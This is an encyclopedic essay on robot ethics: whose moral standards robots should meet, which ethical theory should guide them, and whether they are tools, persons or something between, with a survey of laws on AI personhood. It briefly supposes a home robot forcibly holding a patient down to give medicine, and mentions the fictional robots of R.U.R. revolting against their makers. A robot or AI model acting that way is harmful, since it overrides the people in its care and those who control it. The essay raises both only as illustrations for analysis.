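# Robot ethics: whose moral standards, which ethical theory, and whether robots are tools

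## What do the three questions ask?

Robot ethics is the branch of applied ethics that deals with how machines acting in the physical world should behave, what people may build and do with them, and who is responsible for the harm they cause. It grew out of computer ethics in the early 2000s, as engineers began to move robots from factory cages to homes, hospitals, roads and battlefields. Much of the debate concerns three questions. Whose moral standards should a robot's behaviour meet? Which ethical theory should guide it? Is a robot only a tool, and if so, should the law treat it like a weapon or like anything else with a computer inside?

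### Robots and autonomy

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, computes what to do and acts physically on the world. In *Robots and Ethics*, the engineer George Bekey (2010) defines it more briefly as a machine that "senses, thinks and acts". He deliberately left "thinks" vague to cover anything from a yes-or-no switch to humanlike reasoning. Self-driving cars count as robots, but software alone does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, only a tiny fraction of robots look human.

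The boundary of what counts as a robot is unclear. The international standard, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), requires a programmed mechanism with "a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles things or positions them. Its definition does not mention sensing, so it covers the ordinary industrial arm, which repeats a fixed script with hardly any sensor input. Factories were installing about 500,000 of these arms a year in the late 2010s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

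An autonomous robot makes most of its decisions by computation, without a human directing each one. A human controls a teleoperated robot from a distance. For example, a surgical robot's arms copy the movements of a surgeon's hands at a console. Roboticists who call a machine autonomous are not claiming that it has free will, though philosophers often think they are.

Many machines are autonomous in one function and teleoperated in another. Bekey's example is the Predator, an American military drone. It takes off, navigates and lands by its own computation, so it is a robot in those functions. He says it is not a robot as a weapon as long as a human decides when to fire, but would become one if it made that decision itself. It is useful to ask about one function at a time because the moral problem usually concerns only one, even though most people would still call the whole aircraft a robot.

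### What "robot ethics" can mean

The philosopher Peter Asaro separates three meanings of "robot ethics" in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?* (2006). It can mean the ethics built into robots, which are the principles a program applies when it selects an action. It can also mean the ethics of the people who design and use robots, or the ethics of how people treat robots, including whether a robot could ever have rights.

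Researchers usually call the study of ethics built into robots "machine ethics". Other labels vary. *Outreach initiative*, from IRI, a robotics institute in Barcelona, uses "robot's ethics" only for speculative matters such as robot rights. Capurro (2011), in *The Quest for Roboethics*, notes that people in the debate sometimes blur the difference between thinking ethically about robots and trying to make robots think ethically.

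Asaro wants to keep the three meanings distinct but study them together, because he thinks they all concern how to share out responsibility in a "socio-technical system", the machine plus the people and institutions around it. In a longer version of the paper, he gives the example of a hospital robot that dispenses drugs. Normally it can serve whoever comes first, but in an epidemic, when supplies are running low, it may have to compare patients' needs, and reasonable people disagree about how to do that. If the engineers copy the hospital's existing policy into the program, they are enforcing that policy's morality through the robot, so the robot's ethics come from people who can be asked to defend them.

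In moral philosophy, a moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and that others can hold responsible for what it does. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong and to which they owe duties. A healthy adult is both, while a newborn is only a moral patient. Every robot is at least what Asaro calls a causal agent, because it makes things happen. That alone does not make it a moral agent, since a hurricane also makes things happen. He suggests treating moral agency as a continuum, with children as a familiar case in between, since they cannot sign contracts and adults do not hold them fully responsible.

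Whether a machine could be a moral agent depends largely on the conditions one sets. Veruggio and Operto (2006), in *Roboethics*, summarise Luciano Floridi's view that any agent that can do good or evil is a moral agent, even without free will, mental states or responsibility. Since responsibility is part of the usual definition, Floridi is in effect proposing to change the concept. The philosopher John Sullins sets stricter conditions in a 2006 article, whose abstract Capurro reprints. He requires that the robot be significantly independent of its programmers and operators, that observers be able to explain its behaviour only by ascribing to it some intention to do good or harm, and that it behave as if it understood a responsibility to some other moral agent. On his account, a robot could meet these conditions without being a person.

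### Four kinds of ethical agent

A finer scale comes from the philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, an essay of 2009. (Moor counts software agents as robots too, but his scale works just as well for physical machines.)

- An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose actions do good or harm, whether or not anybody meant them to. Moor's example is the robot camel jockey in Qatar, which reduced the exploitation of children as riders.
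- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, typically safety or security, built into its design, and does no reasoning about them. Moor mentions aircraft that warn their pilots of the ground. An industrial arm that halts when a worker opens the gate of its enclosure is the same sort of thing.
- An explicit ethical agent has general principles, applies them to varied situations and works out a reasonable resolution when they conflict. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots are of this kind, with their three laws against harming humans, disobeying them and failing to protect themselves, in that order of priority. Moor also imagines a relief robot that decides whom to help first after a hurricane.
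- A full ethical agent can do all this and also has consciousness, intentionality (states of mind that are about something) and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard case. Among robots one has to go to fiction, for instance to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, whose artificial workers revolt against their makers.

A machine can be several kinds of agent at once. Moor recommends that researchers aim for explicit agents, because he thinks those who aim for full agents are aiming too high for now and those who settle for implicit agents are "content with too little". His scheme is still discussed, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses its value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

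### Three families of theory

An explicit ethical agent needs principles, and moral philosophers mostly draw theirs from one of three families.

Consequentialism judges an act by the value of its outcomes. Its best-known form is the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, who measured that value in happiness and counted everyone's happiness equally.

Under deontology, whether an act is right depends on duties and prohibitions, which good outcomes do not simply override. Santa Clara University summarizes Immanuel Kant's classic version as acting only on rules one would impose on every rational agent, and never treating a person merely as a means.

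In virtue ethics, the right action is what a person of good character would do. The theory goes back to Aristotle and gives more weight to traits such as honesty, courage and kindness, and to judgement gained through practice, than to rules.

The families of ethical theory tend to agree in everyday cases, for example that robbing a patient is wrong. When they disagree, it is hard to choose between them because, as Asaro observes, no single moral theory is generally accepted.

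### Where the questions came from

The engineer Gianmarco Veruggio coined the word "roboethics" in 2002, as he recalls in *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*. In January 2004 his Scuola di Robotica, a robotics school in Genoa, brought philosophers, lawyers, theologians and roboticists together in Sanremo for the first international symposium on roboethics. Later that year the Robotics and Automation Society of the IEEE, the international body of electrical engineers, set up a technical committee on the subject, which held a workshop in Barcelona in April 2005. The work had some urgency, and Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, pointed to South Korea, which had put more than 30 companies and 1,000 scientists to work on "a robot in every home by 2010".

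The question of whose standards came up almost at once. Veruggio (2005), in *The Birth of Roboethics*, reports that the anthropologist Daniela Cerqui found three attitudes among the people at Sanremo. Some thought their work was purely technical, some worried about whether robots would behave well in the near future, and others worried about long-term matters such as the gap between rich and poor countries. He adds that the values behind "good" and "bad" in such talk are relative, and are those of today's industrialised countries. Veruggio and Operto say that European literature is full of automata that rebel, while the machines in Japanese mythology are always friendly. That is a sweeping claim, but the worry behind it is fair, since a robot designed in one country may be used in another. Asaro gave the question its sharpest wording, asking whose ethical system a robot is using, "for what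 purpose and in whose interests?" The question is whose view a robot's behaviour should satisfy when people with a stake in what it does disagree about what is right.

Answering the question of theory requires a general account of right and wrong that could settle cases nobody specified in advance. Veruggio's 2006 roadmap, which had more than 50 contributors, contains a rough version of the question: "Which kind of 'ethics' is a robotics one?" The contributors set it aside, looking only about ten years ahead and choosing to study the ethics of designers, manufacturers and users before any artificial ethics in the machine. In 2011 Sullins listed it among the field's open questions and split it into how a machine would recognise that a situation is morally charged and which ethical system it should then use.

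The question of whether robots are tools leads to the question of what sort of tool they are. The views of robots that Veruggio collected range from "nothing but machines" to the claim that they will be a new species, morally better than their makers. On the first view, robots are instruments, so responsibility for what they do rests with humans alone. Asaro describes robots without moral agency as extensions of human agents, "like guns and automobiles". But legislators treat guns and cars very differently, so calling a robot a tool does not settle how to regulate it. It could be classed as a weapon, or as a computing artefact, meaning any made thing that includes an executing computer program, from a web page to a robot. Bekey, asked in view of future international law whether to define robots separately from intelligent munitions, saw no use in it, since a military robot is a robot used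 for military purposes. If he is right, the law cannot tell whether something is a weapon from whether it is a robot.

### A refused dose of medicine

Suppose a robot in an elderly woman's home reminds her each evening to take her medicine. One evening she refuses. Her daughter has asked to be told whenever this happens, but the woman does not want her daughter to know. Under the maker's policy, the robot records every refusal and alerts a nurse after the third in a row. No human is directing the robot that evening. It can repeat the reminder, drop the matter or call the daughter.

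Whose standards should the robot meet? The patient wants silence, and the daughter wants a call tonight. The maker's policy matches the patient's wish for two evenings but goes against it on the third. The doctor's standards and the country's privacy laws are also relevant.

Different facts matter under each theory. A consequentialist would ask what the medicine is for, since missing a heart drug is worse than missing a vitamin, and how likely the patient is to stop trusting a robot that reports on her. A deontologist would ask whether a call would break a duty to respect her refusal or keep her confidence, and whether anyone made the daughter a promise. A virtue ethicist would consider what a kind and honest nurse would do, who might begin by asking the patient why she does not want the medicine.

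The third question is whether the robot is a tool. If it is, the maker and whoever set it up are responsible when it calls the daughter, much as the person who sets an alarm clock is responsible for waking the household. They are also responsible if the robot stays silent and the patient falls ill. A pillbox with a loudspeaker and a phone connection could do everything described so far, which is a reason to apply ordinary rules on products and data. But a robot arm strong enough to lift the patient out of bed could also hold her down and push the pill into her mouth. Hardly anything else a family can buy for the home could do that, so the comparison with weapons is a little relevant even to a home robot.

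An answer to any one of these questions limits the possible answers to the others. If robots are tools, they have no ethics of their own, so the remaining questions are which ethical theory designers should build into a robot and which people's standards it should follow. If a robot were a full ethical agent, the first question would be whether anyone may impose standards on it.

If the patient has the final say, the robot can't follow any theory on which a good enough outcome justifies calling her daughter over the patient's objection. Choosing a theory first likewise limits whose standards the robot can follow. A strict duty of confidentiality would prevent it from calling the daughter and from sending the nurse the alert the maker wants. Someone who chooses consequentialism must still say whose ranking of outcomes the robot should use, because the patient may prefer a clear head to a longer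 life while her daughter prefers the reverse.

The answer to the legal question also sets limits. If the law treats the robot like any other computing artefact, the maker is largely free to set the robot's policy, within the rules on safety and privacy. If the state licensed home robots as many countries license guns, officials would decide who may own one and what it may do before the maker, the daughter or the patient had any say.

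## Is a robot only a tool?

The tool view holds that robots are only instruments and that humans alone are responsible for what robots do. Critics dispute different parts of this view, so this section first explains how its defenders construct it.

### Servants with owners

In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2010) points out that people design, build and own robots. They also choose a robot's goals, either directly or by choosing how it will acquire them. Bryson argues that this is true even of robots that learn, because somebody decided to build a machine that learns. She therefore assigns responsibility for damage as she would with any other tool, ordinarily to the operator, or to the manufacturer if the fault lies in the manufacturing. She sees no more technological reason to expect moral agency from a gun that moves by itself than from a dishwasher.

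She used "slave" to mean a servant that someone owns, and she approved of having servants only where it dehumanises nobody. She later said in *The Robot Uprising*, an episode of the podcast Imaginary Worlds, that she regretted the title because people took her to mean that robots could be human and that their owners should treat them badly anyway.

Much of Bryson's chapter concerns the harm that follows when people think of robots as persons. People have limited time and attention, and they may spend it on robots instead of friends because a robot is easier company. Its owner can delete an embarrassing moment from its memory or switch it off to go to bed early. Bryson admits that such an attachment may do some people more good than harm, much as dogs improve the health of isolated old people. Institutions also cause harm when they use machines to avoid responsibility. In her example of an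 unstaffed railway station, a train fails to make its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning, and nobody is there to apologise or find the passengers a taxi to the airport. The company saves a salary and takes responsibility only for the level of service a machine can provide.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett advised treating anything that seems to act on intentions as an agent, because wrongly dismissing a sentient being would have too serious consequences. Bryson replies that this caution also has bad consequences, as just described.

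Bryson thinks it unlikely that a machine could suffer, though she does not prove it impossible, and she argues that nobody should build one that does. Her ideal robot has a mass-produced body, a continuous off-site backup of its memory and as little human likeness as possible, so that nobody in a burning building would hesitate to save a person instead of the robot. *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (Bryson, 2016), a later essay, compares giving a robot the ability to suffer with putting faulty brakes on a car.

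So Bryson's tool view is partly a rule for builders. If a robot suffered, that would mean a builder had broken the rule, not that the rule was wrong. It is less clear what the owner should then do, though Bryson thinks owning a person is always wrong. The philosopher Steve Petersen thinks that artificial people with full ethical standing are possible, and that having them do menial work need not be a new form of slavery.

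### Designer, machine and user

The philosopher Deborah Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of action. On the standard account, a moral agent's behaviour has to meet five conditions:

1. The agent has mental states, among them an intention to act.
2. Its body does something.
3. The mental states cause the movement.
4. The movement has an effect on the world.
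5. The effect falls on somebody whom it can harm or help.

Johnson grants that computers can meet the last four conditions, but she argues that they can't meet the first, because an intention to act comes from freedom. In her example, John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires about Mary, and each has a gun within reach. Only John forms the intention to shoot, because he freely chooses to.

The weak step in Johnson's argument is her conclusion that computers "can never be" moral agents. She concedes that human freedom is somewhat mysterious and that nobody can know whether a learning machine's unpredictability is the same sort of thing, which is a reason to suspend judgement.

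The rest of Johnson's account does not depend on that step. Suppose a child is killed by stepping on a landmine years after a war. Neither the mine's designers nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why it was there and why it exploded when she stepped on it. Johnson says the same of a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them and learns better methods as it goes. Its makers may not know what it will do next, but she thinks they took that risk and are still responsible. She also rejects the idea that tools are morally neutral. She calls a computer a moral entity but not a moral agent, and thinks anyone judging what happened should examine the designer, the artefact and the user together.

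Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, turn this into advice about how to describe machines. One can accurately describe a hospital's drug-dispensing robot as something that decides by itself or as a device that the hospital's staff configured. They argue that where responsibility is at stake, people should choose the description that connects the machine to those who create and deploy it, because the other one hides them. This version does not depend on a theory of free will. But practical advice should be judged by its results, and some philosophers think that learning machines will sometimes do harm for which no human seems fairly answerable, a problem called the responsibility gap.

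### The five British principles

In September 2010 two British research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, held a retreat on robotics for people from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences. According to Bryson, who took part, the government side feared that the public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. Nobody had asked for a document, but the academics wanted the retreat to produce a tangible result.

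*Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) reprints, with only minor corrections, five British rules that went online in 2011. The first three correct Asimov's laws, which tell robots how to behave as if they were people. The British rules are for the humans who design, sell and use robots.

1. Robots are multi-use tools, and nobody should design them solely or mainly to kill or harm humans, except in the interests of national security. The authors had in mind guns and knives, which most societies control without banning. They wanted to keep robot weapons out of civil society, and they added the exception, which critics dispute, because armies were already using robots as weapons.
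2. Humans, not robots, are the responsible agents, and robots should comply with existing law and rights, including privacy, as far as practicable. Designers are not lawyers, and the authors thought they needed reminding that the most effective robot may not be a lawful one. A care robot could usefully record a vulnerable person day and night for the hospital, but she also has a right to privacy and to refuse treatment.
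3. Robots are products, and their designers should assure their safety and security. Bryson explains that the authors wanted to stop manufacturers from escaping liability by claiming that robots are special. The group also deleted a phrase that would have let owners equip a robot to defend itself, for example with a taser.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Their machine nature should be transparent, and nobody should use an illusion of emotions to exploit vulnerable users. The authors imagined a company telling the family of someone attached to a robot toy that the toy has needs, and charging for them. They found this rule the hardest to word.
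5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. A person whom a robot has harmed needs somewhere to start. In Britain there is a register of who is responsible for each car but none for cats, and the authors thought robots should be more like cars.

The academics agreed most on the worry behind the fourth rule. Bryson recalls "striking unanimity" that the greatest moral hazard of robots was their charisma, together with people's eagerness to identify with them. In the mid-1990s, she worked on a humanoid robot that did not function at all, yet well-educated colleagues told her, unprompted, that it would be unethical to unplug it. The academics feared that companies and governments would exploit this confusion to blame robots for human decisions. The principles later went into BS 8611, a British Standard on ethical robot design published in 2016.

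The psychologist Tony Prescott (2017), in *Robots are not just tools*, objects that the British group goes from saying that robots are tools, which is true of most robots today, to saying that they are just tools, which rules out their being anything else. A robot might be both a tool and a companion. He also separates what robots are from how people see them, and doubts the group's assumption that people will see a robot as a tool unless its design misleads them. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of a few moving geometric shapes, and viewers described the shapes as persons even though nobody had hidden from them that they were watching shapes.

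Bryson's reply is that this helps her side. If people can care about fictional characters and obvious cartoons, a companion robot can comfort someone without deceiving her, and its makers lose their excuse for deception. On that point she is right, though it doesn't meet Prescott's deeper worry. He describes a case in which robots have acquired some capacity to suffer while people go on seeing them as tools, and a habit of insisting that they are just tools would make the mistake harder to notice. (Prescott is a director of a company that develops companion robots, as he discloses.)

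### Three claims in one

The tool view usually combines the claims that robots are not moral agents, that they are not moral patients, and that they should not be legal persons (holders of rights and duties in law). Even careful writers confuse these claims. Bryson, for example, at one point explains "moral agency" as being something to which people owe obligations, which most philosophers call being a moral patient.

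Ordinary cases show that the claims are independent. A newborn baby is not a moral agent, but she is a moral patient and a legal person. A company is a legal person, and many philosophers think it can act wrongly, but its owners do not wrong the company itself by dissolving it, though they may wrong its staff. An enslaved adult was a moral agent and a moral patient, but the law treated them as property.

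So an argument about one claim needs a further step before it bears on another. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* accepts this. It predicts that engineers will one day build military robots that respond to moral considerations and to blame, but holds that these robots will still not be moral patients because they will be unable to feel pain. Sullins, by contrast, holds that a robot that passes his tests for agency has moral rights as well as responsibilities. He needs an extra premise for this, because it is not obvious that anything able to do wrong can also be wronged.

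### Agency without a mind

Nobody knows how to settle whether a machine has a mind, so in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders propose a definition of agency that doesn't depend on the answer. They count something as an agent if it responds to its surroundings (interactivity), can change its state without a stimulus (autonomy) and can change the rules by which its state changes (adaptability).

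Whether a thing has these features depends on what they call the level of abstraction, the set of observable facts that somebody chooses to consider. A nurse may see the drug-dispensing robot answer requests, check its stock unprompted and learn from experience whom to serve first. An engineer who can read the program sees a fixed procedure for adjusting some numbers, and at that level the robot is not adaptable. To judge an agent morally, one sets a threshold on the observable facts, such as a maximum dose. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any of them violates it. Organisations and animals can also be moral agents in this sense.

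The usual conditions for holding somebody responsible are much more demanding than Floridi and Sanders' conditions for moral agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three: the person had some control over the outcome, could consider the consequences and was free to choose. Floridi and Sanders leave these out because they separate moral agency from responsibility.

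Defenders of the tool view question the choice of level of abstraction. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *The ethics of designing artificial agents*, look at the machine as its designer does. They argue that if it works from a table of rules it cannot modify, it is not a moral agent and the designer bears full responsibility. Even if it can rewrite the whole table and meets every condition that Floridi and Sanders set, the designer keeps strong responsibility. Floridi and Sanders could accept much of this, but then it is hard to see what calling the machine evil adds. They suggest modifying, disconnecting or deleting a bad artificial agent, which people already do with faulty equipment.

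Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, argues that a robot must have independence, apparent intentions and an apparent sense of responsibility to be a moral agent. He compares such a robot to a guide dog. People have bred and trained dogs for human purposes, so a guide dog is in a way a piece of technology, yet people praise the dog as well as the trainer. He thinks a robot that looks after old people could earn the same treatment if the only way to make sense of its behaviour is to ascribe to it a belief that it has a duty to its patients, even if that belief is only apparent.

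Sullins also answers an experiment by Selmer Bringsjord, who programmed a robot called PERI either to hold on to a globe, which stood for doing good, or to drop it, which stood for doing wrong. PERI's program determines everything it does, and adding a random element would make it less predictable but no freer. Sullins replies that culture, education and brain chemistry program people too, so a test that PERI fails because it is programmed would disqualify everyone.

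Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, dispute that parallel. They draw on the philosopher Alfred Mele's view that autonomy depends partly on how an agent came by its values. On this view, a man who was brainwashed into his values is not autonomous, however well he reasons from them. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that even if a robot had every capacity of a moral agent, having been engineered would undermine its autonomy. This argument seems better than Johnson's because we can investigate how a machine got its values. It is least convincing for a robot that has learned its values over years of experience, much as a child does.

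Johnson's objection to apparent beliefs is that calling a machine's states "mental" only stretches the word. The objection is more pressing now that a robot running on a language model can talk fluently about its duty to a patient. Such a robot may come close to passing Sullins's tests of intention and responsibility. It seems likelier that the tests are too easy to pass than that the world now contains many new moral agents.

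### Appearances, animals and the Roman division

Other critics set aside the question of agency and ask how people should treat robots. In articles from around 2010, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argues that moral consideration arises from relationships. He points out that nobody can directly check whether another being is conscious, so people have always relied on how animals, and even other humans, appear to them in a shared life. On this view, a robot that has a place in a household may deserve some consideration because of that place, whether or not it is conscious.

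But a manufacturer controls how a robot appears, so if attachment creates duties, a company can create duties by making its robot whimper. The British group wrote its fourth principle to prevent this. A purely relational account also offers little protection to a creature that suffers and that nobody cares about. Coeckelbergh could fairly answer that demanding proof of inner properties has also caused mistakes, since people long used that demand to dismiss the pain of animals.

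Kate Darling, who studies human-robot interaction at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, draws a more practical comparison with animals in *The New Breed* (2021). People have used animals for work, war and company for thousands of years without regarding them as people. An ox or a dog acts on its own, but the law still holds its owner responsible for the damage it causes. Darling also suggests that cruelty to lifelike robots might make people more callous, much as Immanuel Kant said cruelty to dogs does.

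A defender of the tool view can accept the lesson about owners without giving up that view. The lesson about cruelty rests on a guess about human psychology that experiments would have to confirm. Even if the guess is right, the duty protects other people, and the robot only incidentally. Kicking a dog is wrong mainly because it hurts the dog, and nobody has shown that kicking a robot hurts the robot.

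David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology, objects to the terms of the dispute. In *Person, Thing, Robot* (2023), he traces the division of everything into persons and things to Roman law and argues that robots fit neither category. He would rather rethink that division than revive the legal status of the Roman slave, who was treated partly as a person and partly as a thing.

His history is sound, but the division is less rigid in practice. Although a dog is property, its owner may go to prison for torturing it, and a company can't vote or marry even though it is legally a person. Lawmakers have adjusted the rights and duties within each category for centuries, and they could do the same for robots without first agreeing on what a robot is. Courts also have to decide who pays for a broken hip before that question is settled.

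### Electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution asking the European Commission to consider several ways of dealing with harm caused by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. One long-term option was to give the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", a new kind of legal person that would be responsible for making good the damage it caused. The members who favoured this were thinking of machines that learn and might behave in ways their makers could not foresee.

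In a 2018 open letter to the Commission, more than 150 experts in robotics, artificial intelligence, law and ethics objected that the Parliament had overestimated what even the best robots could do, and that no existing model of personhood fits robots. If a robot were a person in the way humans are, it would have human rights, such as a right to dignity. If it were a person in the way companies are, humans would have to represent and direct it, and then those humans might as well be liable.

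Bryson made a related argument in 2017 with two legal scholars, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant. Ning and Ding (2026), in *Beyond Tools and Persons*, summarise it as a warning about "responsibility laundering", in which people shield themselves behind autonomous proxies. The comparison with companies supports the warning, because a company has assets that a court can seize and directors it can sometimes punish. A robot has no money unless the law makes somebody provide it, and in that case an insurance fund would pay compensation without the robot being a legal person.

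The Commission never proposed such a status. In October 2020 the Parliament itself said it was unnecessary to give AI systems legal personality, reasoning that the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them.

### American laws against AI personhood

Several American states have gone further and ruled personhood out in advance. Idaho enacted such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, an article in The Regulatory Review by Tony Rost, director of the organisation The Harder Problem. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. As of June 2026, bills were pending in Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri.

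Legislators who proposed denying legal status to AI were not always thinking of robots. In November 2024, voters in Everett, Washington, gave legal rights to the Snohomish River. Three months later, a state representative introduced a bill against granting legal status to nonhuman entities, including AI, weather and astronomical objects. The Washington, South Carolina and Missouri bills list the same 11 prohibited categories, with definitions copied from Utah's law. The Oklahoma bill's sponsor had a motive closer to the tool view. He wanted to prevent companies from shifting responsibility for accidents "onto the AI".

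Some of the bills address consciousness as well as legal status. Ohio's would treat no AI system as conscious or self-aware, and Missouri's would declare AI systems "non-sentient entities" for all purposes of state law. When asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, the Ohio bill's sponsor cited the doctrine that humans are made in God's image.

Rost objects that a legislature cannot settle a scientific question by statute. Laws that define death or intoxication rest on broad scientific agreement, but there is no such agreement on machine consciousness. He accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. But when researchers surveyed 582 AI experts, the median estimate was a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. None of the laws or bills has an expiry date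 or a procedure for scientific review. Rost suggests a ten-year limit after which legislators must vote again, or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has materially changed.

He exaggerates when he says that these laws close the question permanently, since any legislature can repeal a statute. His more plausible fear is that officials will stop asking it. In 1996, for example, Congress barred the federal Centers for Disease Control from spending money to promote gun control. It did not forbid research on gun violence, yet funding for that research fell by 96 percent and stayed low for 24 years.

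His objection applies much better to the measures declaring that no machine is conscious, which could be false, than to those that only withhold legal personhood from robots. Legislators create legal personhood, so withholding it may be unwise but cannot be a factual error. Declaring that machines are not conscious is also unnecessary for most sponsors' purpose, which is to keep companies from blaming their software. A single sentence making owners and makers liable would achieve that, whether or not the software feels anything. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights organisation, has challenged Utah's law on different grounds, arguing that it breaches the separation of powers. The case was still pending in June 2026.

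### A status in between

Engineering academics Huansheng Ning and Jianguo Ding proposed a middle position in April 2026. They would score every robot or AI agent as minimal, moderate or deep on four dimensions: computation, physical action, social ties and independent thinking. They would then use the scores to place it in one of three tiers.

| Tier | Typical cases | Treatment in law |
|---|---|---|
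| Confined actors | Industrial arms, diagnostic software | Stricter product liability and safety certification |
| Socially aware interactors | Companion robots, AI tutors | Duties of care for makers and deployers, and limited "operational rights" for the machine |
| Integrated agents | Future general AI, autonomous city infrastructure | Qualified legal personhood, on the model of companies |

The proposal gives the most weight to social ties, and its scores are meant to reflect what happens after the sale. A cleaning robot that becomes an old man's main companion could move up a tier without a change to its hardware. This is the best part of the proposal, because people do come to depend on machines, and a regulator who looks only at the maker's intended use will miss that. Regulators can also apply the scheme without deciding whether a robot is conscious.

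The sorting does not work yet. Ning and Ding acknowledge that nobody has validated the combined scores, that the thresholds are vague and that makers might tone down a robot's social cues to keep it in a lower tier. The definitions also leave some robots out. Confined actors score above minimal on only one or two dimensions, the middle tier requires at least moderate social ties, and the top tier requires depth on all four dimensions. A driverless lorry that computes, moves and plans with great independence but has no social ties fits none of these tiers.

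The case for personhood in the top tier is weak. Ning and Ding call it practically necessary for clear accountability, but do not explain how a robot would pay damages or what would stop its maker from using it to avoid liability. To avoid obligations, they expect, makers will understate what their machines can do. But a maker could also be tempted to build in enough independence to reach the top tier, where the robot could be held responsible instead.

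The middle tier, operational rights, includes a sensible protection against arbitrary deactivation. Ning and Ding explain that these rights would protect the humans who depend on the robot and don't imply that the robot has moral standing. If a company shuts down the servers behind an old woman's companion robot, she is the one who suffers. A law could require the company to keep the service running for a fixed number of years, or to hand over the software when it stops. This would protect her just as well as a right held by the robot, and she could enforce it herself, so the robot doesn't need a new status.

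## Should a robot make moral judgements at all?

Even if robots are only tools, somebody has to decide how much moral judgement to leave to them. The makers of a care robot can fix in advance what it does when a patient refuses a pill, or they can program it to represent what matters, such as her health and her right to refuse, and to weigh these itself. The second kind of robot is an explicit agent in Moor's sense. Many writers call it an "artificial moral agent", which is misleading because few people who want to build one think anyone could hold it responsible.

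### Why people want moral machines

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, the ethicists van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) collect and criticize the arguments for robots that make moral judgements. One common argument is that designers can't predict everything that will happen to a robot in a hospital or on a road, so they can't specify the right response to each case in advance. The roboticist Matthias Scheutz thinks any ordinary decision can become a moral dilemma in which every option, including doing nothing, may harm someone. He concludes that robots must be able to detect and resolve such dilemmas much as people do.

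Another argument is that a robot needs some grasp of what matters in order to protect people. In his contribution to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), the roboticist Alan Winfield imagines a child who is absorbed in her phone and about to walk into a hole in the pavement. A good passer-by would stop her. To do the same, a robot would have to predict where she was going, count a fall as bad and compare its options. A robot with only a collision sensor would avoid bumping into her but would not stop her from falling.

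Supporters also expect the public to trust robots more if the machines have moral limits built in.

Someone who sees robots as tools, and doesn't believe they could be persons, can still favour machine ethics. In *Will Robots Need Their Own Ethics?*, the cognitive scientist Steve Torrance grants for the sake of argument that robots without feelings can have no real duties or rights. He still wants designers to develop a "paraethics", a set of quasi-moral expectations about how robots treat people, because robots will make decisions that would be morally serious if a human made them.

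### The critique and the replies

Some machine ethicists say that moral machines are inevitable, since robots are already entering hospitals and armies. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that working in a morally charged place is different from having a moral role. Nobody expects a therapy dog in a care home to reason about ethics. Corti, a program that analyses emergency calls, estimates from a caller's breathing and speech whether he is having a heart attack, but the human operator decides what to do. Winfield agrees that moral machines are not inevitable. The philosopher Fabio Fossa calls Corti a poor example because it only advises. If a city automated its whole emergency service, the system would take over the operator's moral role as well. That is true, but the city would still have chosen to automate it. *Making Moral Machines*, a fuller defence of such machines by Formosa and Ryan,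 concedes that inevitability is no reason in favour of anything.

The dispute about preventing harm matters more. Engineers have always dealt with dangerous machines by adding guards or limiting where people use them. Lawnmowers have blade covers, and people don't use chainsaws in day-care centres. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins see no reason to treat robots differently, and think calling a safe robot "moral" invites users to believe it cares about them.

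Formosa and Ryan reply that safety alone does not settle several kinds of case. A robot may allow harm by doing nothing, as when someone falls into a river beside it. A triage robot with too little medicine has to weigh one patient's safety against another's. Safety can also conflict with other values, for example when a patient refuses her medicine. In such cases they want the robot to make the moral judgement, but only if handing the decision to a human would be impossible, too slow or inappropriate. Fossa adds the case of a very weak but mentally competent patient who decides to stop eating. A robot that kept feeding her without hurting her would be safe, but many people would consider this immoral.

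These cases show that a safe robot can behave badly, but not that the robot must make the moral judgements itself. The designers of the feeding robot could make it stop whenever a competent patient refuses food. The philosopher Alejandro Rosas, who supports machine ethics, agrees that in a limited job, programmers can use moral principles to write rules of the form "if the facts are these, do that", and the robot only has to establish the facts. He thinks robots will need moral reasoning of their own once they can learn about any subject and move about freely.

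Van Wynsberghe and Robbins make a similar argument about complexity. Nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, but this is harmless because the program can only play Go. Formosa and Ryan object that no one can confine a car that way. The philosopher Erica Neely sees a double standard here, because people are unpredictable too and society locks up only those who have broken its rules. But we have long experience with people and none with a new model of robot.

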